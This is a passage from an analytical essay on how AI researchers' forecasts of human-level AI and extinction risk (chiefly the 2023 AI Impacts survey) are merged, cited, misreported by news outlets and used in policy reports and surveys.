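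Quoting only 2116 is as misleading as quoting only 2047. Even the answers about occupations do not support the claim that automation will take a century. They give a 10% chance of full automation by 2037 and, on the curve in Adamczewski's comparison, a 20% chance by 2051. That curve does not reach 80% until 2843. A writer who says that researchers "expect" full automation in 2116 therefore hides the substantial chances that it will arrive much earlier or much later.

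Writers can also quote the later date while suggesting that automation is close, so readers can't infer a writer's attitude to AI from the date alone. Catacora put 2116 in the headline but told readers that widespread job automation was "on the horizon", because researchers now expected it sooner than before.

### Merging the two sets of answers

Adamczewski doubts that publishing the dates side by side can prevent selective quotation. He expects most people to remember only one headline result, and thinks that two results make it easier to pick the one that fits what they already believe. He would instead make the merged forecast, with its 50% date of 2073, the headline. Because more people answered the HLMI question, he resamples the FAOL answers until both questions have equal weight. Otherwise, 69% of the answers would come from the HLMI question, which would pull the merged date earlier.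 He prefers to quote the range from the 20% point in 2048 to the 80% point in 2103, and adds that writers can round these years to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything useful.

The merged date may not match anyone's belief. Suppose every researcher would answer 20 years if asked about tasks and 80 years if asked about occupations. If half of them get each question, the average is 50 years, which none of them would give as an answer to either question.

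The published date of 2047 has the same weakness, since it combines two answer formats. Adamczewski points out that anyone who objects to merging differently worded questions should also object to merging the formats. They would then have to report four dates instead of two. The comparison isn't perfect, because both formats ask about the same event, while some respondents may have thought the questions about tasks and occupations described different events.

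Merging also mixes HLMI answers, which assume that science continues undisturbed, with FAOL answers, which do not. The merged curve therefore only partly allows for disruption.

Adamczewski's suggested description, that researchers were asked when it will be feasible "to automate all tasks or occupations", can cause another misunderstanding. If A means that machines can do all tasks and B that they can do all occupations, then

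P(A or B) ≥ max(P(A), P(B)).

The HLMI group gave A about a 50% chance of happening by 2048, so the chance that at least one of the two has happened by then should be no lower. The merged forecast is only 20%. The "or" in his description means that some people answered one question and some the other, but readers could easily take it to mean whichever event comes first.

The 20% also depends on Adamczewski's decision to pool answers with the median. AI Impacts averages probabilities instead, which would give roughly 34%, or one chance in three. That is the average of 50%, where the published HLMI curve stands in 2047, and about 17% for FAOL, taken from a straight line between 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051. The same calculation gives a 50% date of about 2080, fairly close to Adamczewski's 2073. The middle of the merged forecast therefore depends less on the pooling method than the early part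 does, and the early part matters most to people worried about early arrival.

Merging gives a fairer summary of the answers than either date alone, because it includes both groups and doesn't let writers choose between two dates. But it can't show what researchers would believe if they resolved the conflict between the two sets of answers. Its main drawback is that readers who see only the merged forecast won't know about the conflict. Writers can avoid this by giving the two original dates alongside the merged range. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement.

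### How to cite the survey

A citation should describe what the machines would be able to do, because readers understand "AGI" and "human-level AI" in different ways. It should also give the year the researchers were surveyed. RAND's review credits its figures to "Grace et al., 2025", the date of the journal article, which makes the answers look two years newer than they are. The citation should include both dates and a range of individual answers.

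A writer with very little space could say that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do all human work by 2047 or by 2116, depending on the wording. With more space, a suitable sentence would be:

In October 2023, AI researchers' pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, if science continued undisturbed. When the question was about every occupation, the pooled answers did not reach 50% until 2116. Among the researchers who gave years in answer to the question about tasks, the middle 70% put the 50% point between 2030 and 2073.

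## How news reports present the surveys

A headline is too short to give both dates, both definitions and the spread of answers, so journalists have to choose which to include. The press covered the 2023 survey in two bursts, first in January 2024, when Grace and colleagues released the preprint, and again in October 2025, when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version. The reports discussed below show how journalists can omit or change a date, but not how often they do.

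### A 5% chance of extinction

According to Scientific American, the headlines of early January 2024 were all "variations on one theme", a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. New Scientist's headline was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". Semafor ran "Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity", and Gizmodo ran "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction". Neither of these last two headlines included the dates 2047 or 2116.

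The 5% is a median, and most respondents gave some other answer. Semafor wrote that "a majority thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. But Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more, so only 20% gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) includes "at least" in the headline but omits it from the sentence about the 58%.

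Other reports confused one statistic with another. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, called the 5% a mean, but the mean answer about extremely bad outcomes was 9%. The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance, but the correct share was 58%. The 48% applies only to people who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. They made up 68% of the sample, so those among them who gave at least a 5% chance were about 33% of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48). For the overall share to reach 58%, nearly 80% of everyone else must have put the chance at 5% or more.

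Gizmodo combined two questions when it reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The median was 5% for extinction through any advance in AI and 10% for failure to control it. Gizmodo also dated the survey to December instead of October. The latest date in the article was 2063, by which AI could do the job of a surgeon or an AI researcher. The article left out the survey's estimate of a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047.

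Some of these journalists seem to have relied on New Scientist instead of the preprint. FOX 9 wrote that New Scientist had published the findings, the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* took its quotation from New Scientist, and the Independent's video caption repeated New Scientist's headline word for word. A large number of similar reports is therefore weak evidence that many journalists read the survey and agreed on what mattered most.

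The headlines also did not mention that researchers had become slightly less pessimistic. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. IT Brew (2024) asked its readers whether 5% was good or bad, and a comparison with the previous survey would have helped them answer.

### Which reports gave the dates and the caveats

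VentureBeat gave a much fuller account of the dates. It began with the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and the 50% chance by 2047, then described both questions and also gave the 2116 date. Under the heading "AI experts aren't fortune tellers (yet)", it quoted the preprint's statement that participants "do not, to our knowledge, have any unusual skill at forecasting in general". It also warned that answers varied widely and depended partly on how the questions were worded.

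Even this report left out how large those effects were. Readers could not tell that the answer format alone had doubled the expected wait for HLMI, or that the two definitions were nearly the same. VentureBeat also wrote that respondents in general saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, but between 41% and 51% gave an answer that high when AI Impacts asked about this directly.

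New Scientist also gave both dates and quoted an outside critic, according to BreezyScroll, a website that reworded its report. The table compares the main reports.

| Report | Main subject | Dates for human-level AI | Authors' caution about forecasting | Named critics of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Arrival dates | 2047 and 2116 | Yes | None |
| BreezyScroll, from New Scientist | Extinction | 2047 and 2116 | Yes | Émile Torres |
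| Gizmodo | Extinction | None | Yes | None |
| Semafor | Extinction | None | No | None |
| Felton | Extinction | None, only a shift of 13 to 48 years | No | None |
| Scientific American | Possible bias in the survey | None | No, but critics raised the problem | Four |
| PYMNTS, October 2025 | Arrival dates | 2047 and 2116 | No | None |

None of the seven news reports included the range of dates that individual researchers gave, although the preprint shows it in a chart. One sentence is enough to tell readers that experts disagree. Piper (2024) wrote in a newsletter for Vox that it was reasonable to look to experts for answers, but that even the most respected researchers "disagree with one another and are radically uncertain" about where AI is heading.

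### What the critics said

New Scientist quoted a critic, Émile Torres, a postdoctoral researcher at Case Western Reserve University's ethics centre (*Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence's Émile Torres weighs in*, 2024). In the part of the article that OODA Loop reprinted, Torres said that there was no need to panic yet and that such surveys "don't have a good track record". New Scientist added that a 2012 study had found experts' predictions about AI no more accurate than the public's.

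That study is presumably Armstrong and Sotala's. If so, it was a poor choice, because its comparison was based on the misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace, whom New Scientist interviewed for the same article, had published the correction in 2016.

Even if researchers had a bad forecasting record, HLMI could arrive before their dates as well as after them, so the record would not be a reason for calm. Torres also suggested that AI might enter another "winter", as it did in the 1970s and 1980s when funding and commercial interest dried up. No winter has come in the three years since, and Todd found that experts' recent errors were mostly in predicting advances later than they happened.

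Scientific American quoted four critics. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher expects. The question about the overall effects of HLMI did include that assumption, but the separate questions about extinction did not. Their medians were also 5% or 10%, so the assumption probably did not produce the result.

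Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation and suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on answers about extremely bad outcomes, which makes a skew toward junior people less worrying, but they could compare only people who had replied.

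Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, worried about the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has given growing attention to AI risk. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to the movement. Grace answered that her colleagues held varied beliefs and that she had written about the arguments against expecting extinction. Whether the results are biased depends on the questions and on who replied, so neither the funding nor Grace's answer settles it.

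These critics were mostly concerned with extinction. The preprint calls the gap of about 70 years between the HLMI and FAOL dates a "surprising finding", but none of the reports in the table quoted anyone on it. The gap is a more direct reason to doubt the dates than the survey's funding, and journalists could have found it in the abstract.

### Old answers reported as new

On 24 October 2025, PYMNTS told its business readers that researchers had released the survey "this month". It did not mention that respondents had answered two years earlier, although the abstract of the journal article begins "In October 2023". PYMNTS then presented the results alongside reports from 2025, such as Stanford University's AI Index, as if they all described the same moment.

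Readers who think old answers are new will also think that researchers expected HLMI in fewer years than they did. The error matters most for the early dates. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 when that was about four years away, but it was about two years away when PYMNTS reported the forecast, so the wait seemed half as long.

No newer results from the series were out yet, but PYMNTS could have said what year the researchers answered. It also wrote that support for giving AI safety research more priority was "up sharply from 49% in 2016". The share was 70% in 2023, but most of the rise had happened by 2022, when it was 68%.

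Müller and Bostrom's paper on their 2012 and 2013 survey appeared on arXiv in August 2025, nine years after it was first published, and a machine-written summary presented it as new research. The abstract gives the survey dates, so the error probably came from treating the posting date as the date of the work.

The median respondent in that survey gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. That was 27 to 37 years away when the experts answered in 2013, but a reader who thinks the answers date from 2025 will take it to be 15 to 25 years away. The old result also looks like new support for the 2047 date, although the experts answered almost a decade before ChatGPT and used a definition that is easier to meet.

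### How 2047 became "2040 at the latest"

Live Science published *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, probably in early 2025, and the news aggregator inkl later carried it. According to the article, a 2023 study of 2,778 scientists suggested that AGI would arrive "by 2040 at the latest". The number of respondents identifies the study as the AI Impacts survey, which had no such result. The article took its figures from about 8,600 predictions compiled by Cem Dilmegani of the research company AIMultiple.

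The year changed first, apparently in AIMultiple's compilation. The new date, 2040, has two likely sources. It is the pooled 50% date for HLMI from the respondents who named years, so someone may have left out those who gave probabilities. It is also the start of the 2040 to 2061 range that Live Science gives for ten surveys taken together. The new date was seven years earlier than the original, and the 2116 date had also disappeared.

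Live Science then presented an even chance as a certainty by writing "at the latest". The survey's pooled forecast gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 37% by 2040. That leaves a chance of about 63% that HLMI would arrive after 2040, which Live Science gave as the latest possible year. Even the group whose pooled date was 2040 left a 50% chance of a later arrival.

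Live Science also changed the event being forecast and left out the condition that science continues undisturbed. It replaced HLMI with AGI, which it defined as a system with "superhuman intelligence", and presented the figure as evidence that the "technological singularity", which usually means runaway progress beyond human control, would come sooner. Respondents did not equate HLMI with this kind of progress. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after 30 years.

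Live Science reports in its introduction that scientists generally expect the singularity before 2040, but three paragraphs later it gives an even chance of human-level intelligence "at some point between 2040 and 2061". An editor could have caught this inconsistency without looking at the survey. The quoted phrase is also unclear, because it literally means that half of the probability falls within those 21 years, but it probably means that the surveys' 50% dates fall within them.

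The mistake matters to the whole compilation because this survey had 2,778 of the ten surveys' 5,288 respondents. Readers of inkl's republished copy of the article would have had to go to Live Science, then AIMultiple, and then the paper to find the 2047 date.

### Stories about named people

News stories about the future of AI often rely on a few prominent people instead of a survey. In late 2025, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the views of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg with those of the LEAP panel. Gizmodo reported that the experts gave the leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance", repeating the Forecasting Research Institute's original description of the result. The 23% was a predicted share of votes, and the institute later corrected its description.

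The end of the article gives a reason to doubt the headline's suggestion that the experts are the better guide. In another of the institute's studies, in 2022, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system did so in July 2025. Readers who stopped at the headline missed this evidence that experts had recently been too cautious, though executives could still be wrong about superintelligence.

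A year later, a headline used the word "experts" for the other side. Defense One published Croxton (2026) on 19 November 2026, and its sister site Nextgov republished it. The headline began *"I was seriously wrong"* and continued "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". Readers cannot tell from such a headline how many experts it refers to or how the journalist chose them.

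The phrase "may arrive as soon as" is just as flexible, because it can describe any date that has some probability. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so a journalist could have written that human-level AI "may arrive as soon as 2027." That headline and the 2047 one would have come from the same curve, not from a disagreement between cautious and excited researchers.

Stories about one forecaster can change direction quickly. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his dates later. A later Chinese report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind", 2026), covered his team's new forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Both reports described real changes in his forecast, but a change by one person shows little about the field, and a forecaster who revises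 often gives journalists many chances to write that "an expert" has changed his mind.

The Chinese report also shows that a story about one person can present numbers carefully. It gave METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It added that other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR was guessing when it attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. None of the survey reports in the table gave a comparable interval for a date.

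Such stories are also much more current. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026, Kokotajlo's team published its forecast on 10 November, and the Chinese report appeared two days later. The survey answers in the PYMNTS story were two years old.

### What a survey adds to the news

Surveys are much better than interviews for showing what the whole field thinks. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed prominent people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gave 99.99%, Musk about 20%, Amodei 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun gave no number but thought it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Every number on the list is at least 10%, whereas 62% of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 10%. The questions differ and the survey is three years older,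 but someone who read only the list would probably think researchers are more pessimistic than most of them were.

Axios also reported Hinton's view that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". The survey collects guesses too, but from thousands of people whom AI Impacts did not choose for their opinions or fame. Most of them also have less to gain from predicting an early date than a company leader does. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw the leaders' claims about AGI as marketing, and that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

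A representative survey can still give inaccurate forecasts, and company leaders forecast better than the experts in Todd's review. Journalists should therefore use surveys to report what researchers believe, but they should also look at forecasters' track records and newer evidence if they want to report when HLMI will arrive.

A headline has room for only one number, and 2047 is a reasonable choice for the HLMI question. The problem is often the word "could", as in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. On the survey's curve, HLMI could also arrive by 2027, so readers can't tell from the headline why it names 2047. "Even odds of human-level AI by 2047, researchers said in 2023" is only two words longer and gives both the probability and the year the researchers answered.

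The date of 2116 would still have to go in the first paragraph, because the headline has no room for it. Lack of space does not excuse the other errors, since "By 2040 at the latest" is longer than "50% by 2047", and "58%" is no longer than "48%".

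## How governments and international assessments use the surveys

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which included an early government estimate of when human-level AI might arrive. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, wrote that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts. The committee concluded that fears about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy.

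The committee also cited a poll in which, it wrote, half of the researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. That is the median year in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The committee called such predictions highly uncertain, but thought that frequent surveys could usefully show how opinion was changing. Müller and Bostrom's survey does not fit the committee's conclusion well, because half of the experts gave human-level AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, within a few years of the White House report.

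### What a survey can support in a policy document

Officials and their advisers use expert opinion about AI to justify waiting, to show that experts take a possibility seriously, to set a planning date, or to show that experts disagree. The surveys support some of these uses much better than others.

The 2016 committee was justifying a decision to wait. A late 50% date only weakly supports waiting, because it leaves a substantial chance that HLMI will arrive earlier. In the first AI Impacts survey, run the same year, the median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2031. A government that needed ten years to set up a testing laboratory and train its staff would have had to start by 2021 to be ready by then.

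Waiting can still make sense if better information will improve later decisions. Whether it does depends on how long preparations take and whether there will be any warning, and a survey of arrival dates measures neither. The committee also argued, without relying on a date, that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. These policies included work on the security and privacy problems of existing systems.

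Surveys are much better evidence that researchers take a possibility seriously, since that is a claim about what they believe. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, told a US Senate subcommittee that he and many other AI researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now thought it could be a few years or decades away. The 2022 survey had shown almost no such change, but in the 2023 survey, three months after the hearing, the HLMI date was 13 years earlier, so other researchers had evidently revised their estimates too.

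A date used for planning should not move by 69 years when the survey question changes from tasks to occupations. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes both dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, but advises US policymakers to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". It also describes wargames in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The report itself gets a definition wrong when it says that the 2116 date requires economic deployment. That mistake could lead a labour ministry to think it will have 69 years to retrain workers after machines become capable of their jobs.

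Surveys are also good evidence that experts disagree, and international assessments have relied heavily on expert disagreement. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) contrasts experts who think a slowdown in AI progress is by far the most likely outcome with others who expect very rapid progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts think that risks such as large-scale unemployment or loss of control are decades away, while others think AI could endanger public safety within a few years.

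The phrase "some experts" could mean half the field or a handful of people, but a survey can give the proportions. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 15% of the answers put HLMI at 2030 or earlier and 15% put it at 2073 or later, which would show a minister that neither group is very small.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition in a series started by the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs the series, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report's section on what AI might be able to do by 2030 uses trends in computing power and test results, four scenarios from the OECD, and estimates by forecasters. The section gives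 no arrival date for human-level AI and no date from a survey of AI researchers.

In the slowest of the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, progress stalls and AI still needs detailed instructions and checking. In the second, AI is a useful assistant, and in the third it is an expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, although robots still mostly lag behind them at physical work. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and report little expert consensus about which is most likely. They give no probabilities, so a reader might assume that each has about a 25% chance.

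The AI Impacts survey could supply a rough minimum probability for the fastest scenario. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is harder to achieve than the scenario because it includes physical work, so the scenario should be at least as likely as HLMI by 2030. The pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2031, and a straight line between those points gives 17.5% for 2030. But the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) does not reach 10% until 2037. The minimum for the scenario is therefore about 17.5% based on the HLMI question, but below 10% based on the FAOL question. These figures would give a minister some evidence that researchers considered the scenario possible, but little help in choosing a budget.

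Bengio and colleagues give probabilities when they discuss whether AI could speed up AI research. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024, three times the earlier pace. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long research projects. This presumably refers to the superforecasters, since 18% is below the AI forecasting experts' original figure.

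The pilot study concerned how fast AI will improve before machines can do everything, which an arrival date for HLMI would not show. AI Impacts had asked researchers about a similar acceleration, but had told them to assume that AI already did nearly all research. Direct evidence was also limited. On one benchmark, AI agents did better than people at two-hour research engineering tasks but worse at eight-hour ones. Bengio writes in his foreword that he and his colleagues added forecasts and scenarios to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

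The two medians are more relevant than a survey date, but they are not clearly more reliable. Bengio and colleagues quote them without giving the number of forecasters or the spread of their answers, and there is no past case of AI automating its own development against which to test either group. A policymaker therefore cannot use track records on elections or wars to settle the large difference between 20% and 8%.

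The estimates also went out of date quickly. The report came out in February 2026, nine months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so a policymaker in December 2026 should probably give rapid acceleration more weight than the superforecasters did. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete 30-minute software tasks with 80% success and, if the trend continued, could manage tasks of several hours by 2027. It had already reached three hours by May 2026. RAND's researchers note that the first edition needed two updates within a year because AI was advancing too fast for an annual schedule.

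### A survey in central-bank research

Economists at central banks need an arrival date less, because they mainly want to know how AI will affect growth and employment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites the 2023 AI Impacts survey in its introduction as an example of research that collects predictions about AI's capabilities. It then reports its own forecasts, collected from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public.

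Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. As in the AI Impacts surveys, respondents had to judge what AI could do, not how widely it was used, and an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. But the slow scenario is much like the one in the LEAP survey, so Bouchard's objection also applies.

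The median respondent in each group expected considerable progress in AI but forecast annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with government and private forecasts of about 2% for the medium term. The economists expected growth of 3.5% if the rapid scenario came true. They also expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, down from 62%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about ten million jobs, to AI.

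Asking for forecasts under each scenario lets the researchers separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy. If p is the chance of rapid progress, a person's overall growth forecast is

p × (growth with rapid progress) + (1 − p) × (growth otherwise).

Suppose two economists both give rapid AI progress a 30% chance and expect 2% economic growth without it. If one expects 6% growth with rapid progress and the other 3%, their overall forecasts are 3.2% and 2.3%, even though they agree on how likely rapid progress is. Karger and colleagues found that most expert disagreement about long-run outcomes was about the effects of a given pace of AI progress rather than the pace itself. Even if a finance ministry knew exactly how fast AI would progress to 2030, most of that disagreement would remain.

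However, the result may understate the importance of timing, because the scenarios end in 2030 while some of the economic forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI in 2040, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economic effects.

### Surveys that policy bodies run themselves

Two American policy organisations ran their own surveys in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked foreign policy experts how AI would affect the balance of power (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked people who work on national security about AI's risks and military uses (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026).

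| | CFR | IST |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 April–16 June 2026 | 30 April–15 July 2026 |
| Responses | 362, of which 237 covered every section | 111, from 350 invitations |
| Recruitment | CFR members and partner institutes | Professional networks and participants' suggestions |
| Respondents | 28% in international relations or security, 17% in AI or computer science | 87% current or former US government staff |
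| Location | 84% in North America | All in the United States |
| Arrival date | Not asked | Years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance |

#### When security practitioners expect AGI

IST asked about "AGI-like" systems, which it defined as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for their arrival was 2032, with 63% of respondents expecting them by that year and 80% by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people said that AI would never reach it.

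The 2032 date is 15 years earlier than the 2047 date for HLMI, but the two are not directly comparable. IST's definition does not require machines to be cheaper than people or to do physical work, and its respondents answered two and a half years later. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the respondents' dates are close to those of the AI Futures Project and Metaculus, and suggest that different groups have recognised the same leap in AI's abilities. But 85% of the respondents work on strategies for AI's risks and opportunities, so many have probably read those forecasts and did not reach their dates independently.

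The survey is better evidence of what security officials believe, which was its purpose. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that misperceptions can cause conflicts between states, so officials' beliefs about AI matter as much as what it can do. Even as a measure of belief, the survey has limits. IST did not choose respondents at random, and people who consider AI important may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Some respondents also rejected the survey's premise. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy."

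People made the results sound more dramatic when they summarised them. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), an account of the launch event, Tkeshelashvili says that most respondents expect AGI-like systems "within a few very short years", but the median was six years away. She also says respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but their median probability was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%.

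The foreword has a similar problem. It states that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 people, who make up 31% of the whole sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their answers do not show whether their estimate was above their limit. Officials who cite the survey should take the numbers from the results chapter.

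#### Who will control AI in 2035

CFR avoided the problem of defining AGI by not asking about it in its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*. Respondents used one slider to show how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI would spread by 2035, and another to show how fragmented its international governance would be. CFR told them to think of the most advanced AI as a moving target. More than 80% expected fragmented governance. On the spread of AI, 46% expected a few actors to remain in control and 54% expected the ability to spread widely. Only 10% chose a score near the middle.

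Disagreement about the pace of AI remained even though the survey left out the date. A respondent who pictured slightly better chatbots in 2035 could put the slider in the same place as one who pictured machines that outperform every scientist. Brandt and Segal suggest that the split may partly reflect different views about whether AI will keep improving as developers use more computing power, but CFR would have had to ask about capabilities to check this.

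The split also depends on the ages of those who answered. Among respondents aged 65 or older, 32% expected control of AI to remain concentrated, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The 65-or-older group made up 41% of those who gave their age. If half as many of them had answered, the overall result would have been almost exactly even. A headline that most experts expect AI to spread would therefore describe CFR's membership more than expert opinion in general.

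Brandt and Segal change one of the findings in CFR's short summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. They write that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious accident "the most likely trigger for change". Respondents said how each of seven events would affect governance if it occurred, not which was most likely to bring about change. The figure for a binding treaty was also above 70%.

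CFR, the OECD and the Chicago Fed economists all asked what the world would be like by a chosen year. This suits officials, who usually plan around a budget or a term of office rather than an event with no fixed date. But asking about fixed years produced later HLMI dates in the AI Impacts surveys, so policy surveys that use this format could also make fast progress look less likely.

### Whether unreliable probabilities should guide policy

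Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to governments giving any weight to estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a trustworthy probability usually comes from many similar past events, as with car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as with asteroid impacts. They argue that neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, so a forecaster's estimate only expresses personal judgment.

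Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record is little evidence of skill with very rare events. If the true chance of an event is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, her forecast is a hundred times too high, but if the event does not happen, it adds only 0.0001 to her Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's private hunch is not such a reason.

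Their essay is about extinction, but much of it also applies to arrival dates, because HLMI has no precedent either and there is no accepted theory for predicting when it will come. The argument is weaker for forecasts of the next few years, which researchers can soon check. It is also weaker for the middle of a forecast, though the conflict between the HLMI and FAOL dates shows that even the middle can be very unstable.

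The usual reply, which AI Impacts also makes, is that a government must rely on some estimate. If it does not prepare for HLMI, it is acting as though early arrival is too unlikely to justify preparing, and citizens cannot examine that judgment either. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society unprotected.

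Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. RAND's advice is similar, but its researchers would also prepare for some unlikely events. They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability.

A government can use an unreliable probability if a more accurate one would lead to the same decision. Suppose a preparation costs C and would prevent a loss of D if HLMI arrived by 2037. It is worth the money if the probability of arrival by then is greater than C/D. The FAOL forecast for 2037 is 10%, and a straight line between the published points on the HLMI curve gives about 31%. A preparation that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth the money under both forecasts, and one that costs 40% is worth it under neither. The decision depends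 on which forecast the government uses only if the cost is between 10% and about 31% of the loss.

So the surveys can help governments decide on cheap precautions even though they cannot establish when HLMI will arrive. But the calculation also needs an estimate of D, the damage that unprepared governments would suffer from HLMI, and this may be as hard to judge as the arrival date. A large enough estimate of D would justify almost any expense, which is one reason to prefer measures with other benefits, such as better cybersecurity.

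Governments can also decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. RAND's researchers suggest reconsidering plans if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. They would base safety measures on what AI can do, but adjust retraining programmes in response to observed changes in the labour market, because those changes leave more time to adapt.

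This approach works only if warning signs come early enough and someone has the power to act on them. IST's respondents were divided on whether reliable signs would precede AGI-like systems, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical, and many saw no process for turning a warning into a decision. AI companies also hold the best evidence about automated research, and RAND's researchers expect them to be reluctant to share it. A government that plans to wait for such a sign would first have to arrange access to the companies' figures.

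## How AI safety funders and career advisers use the dates

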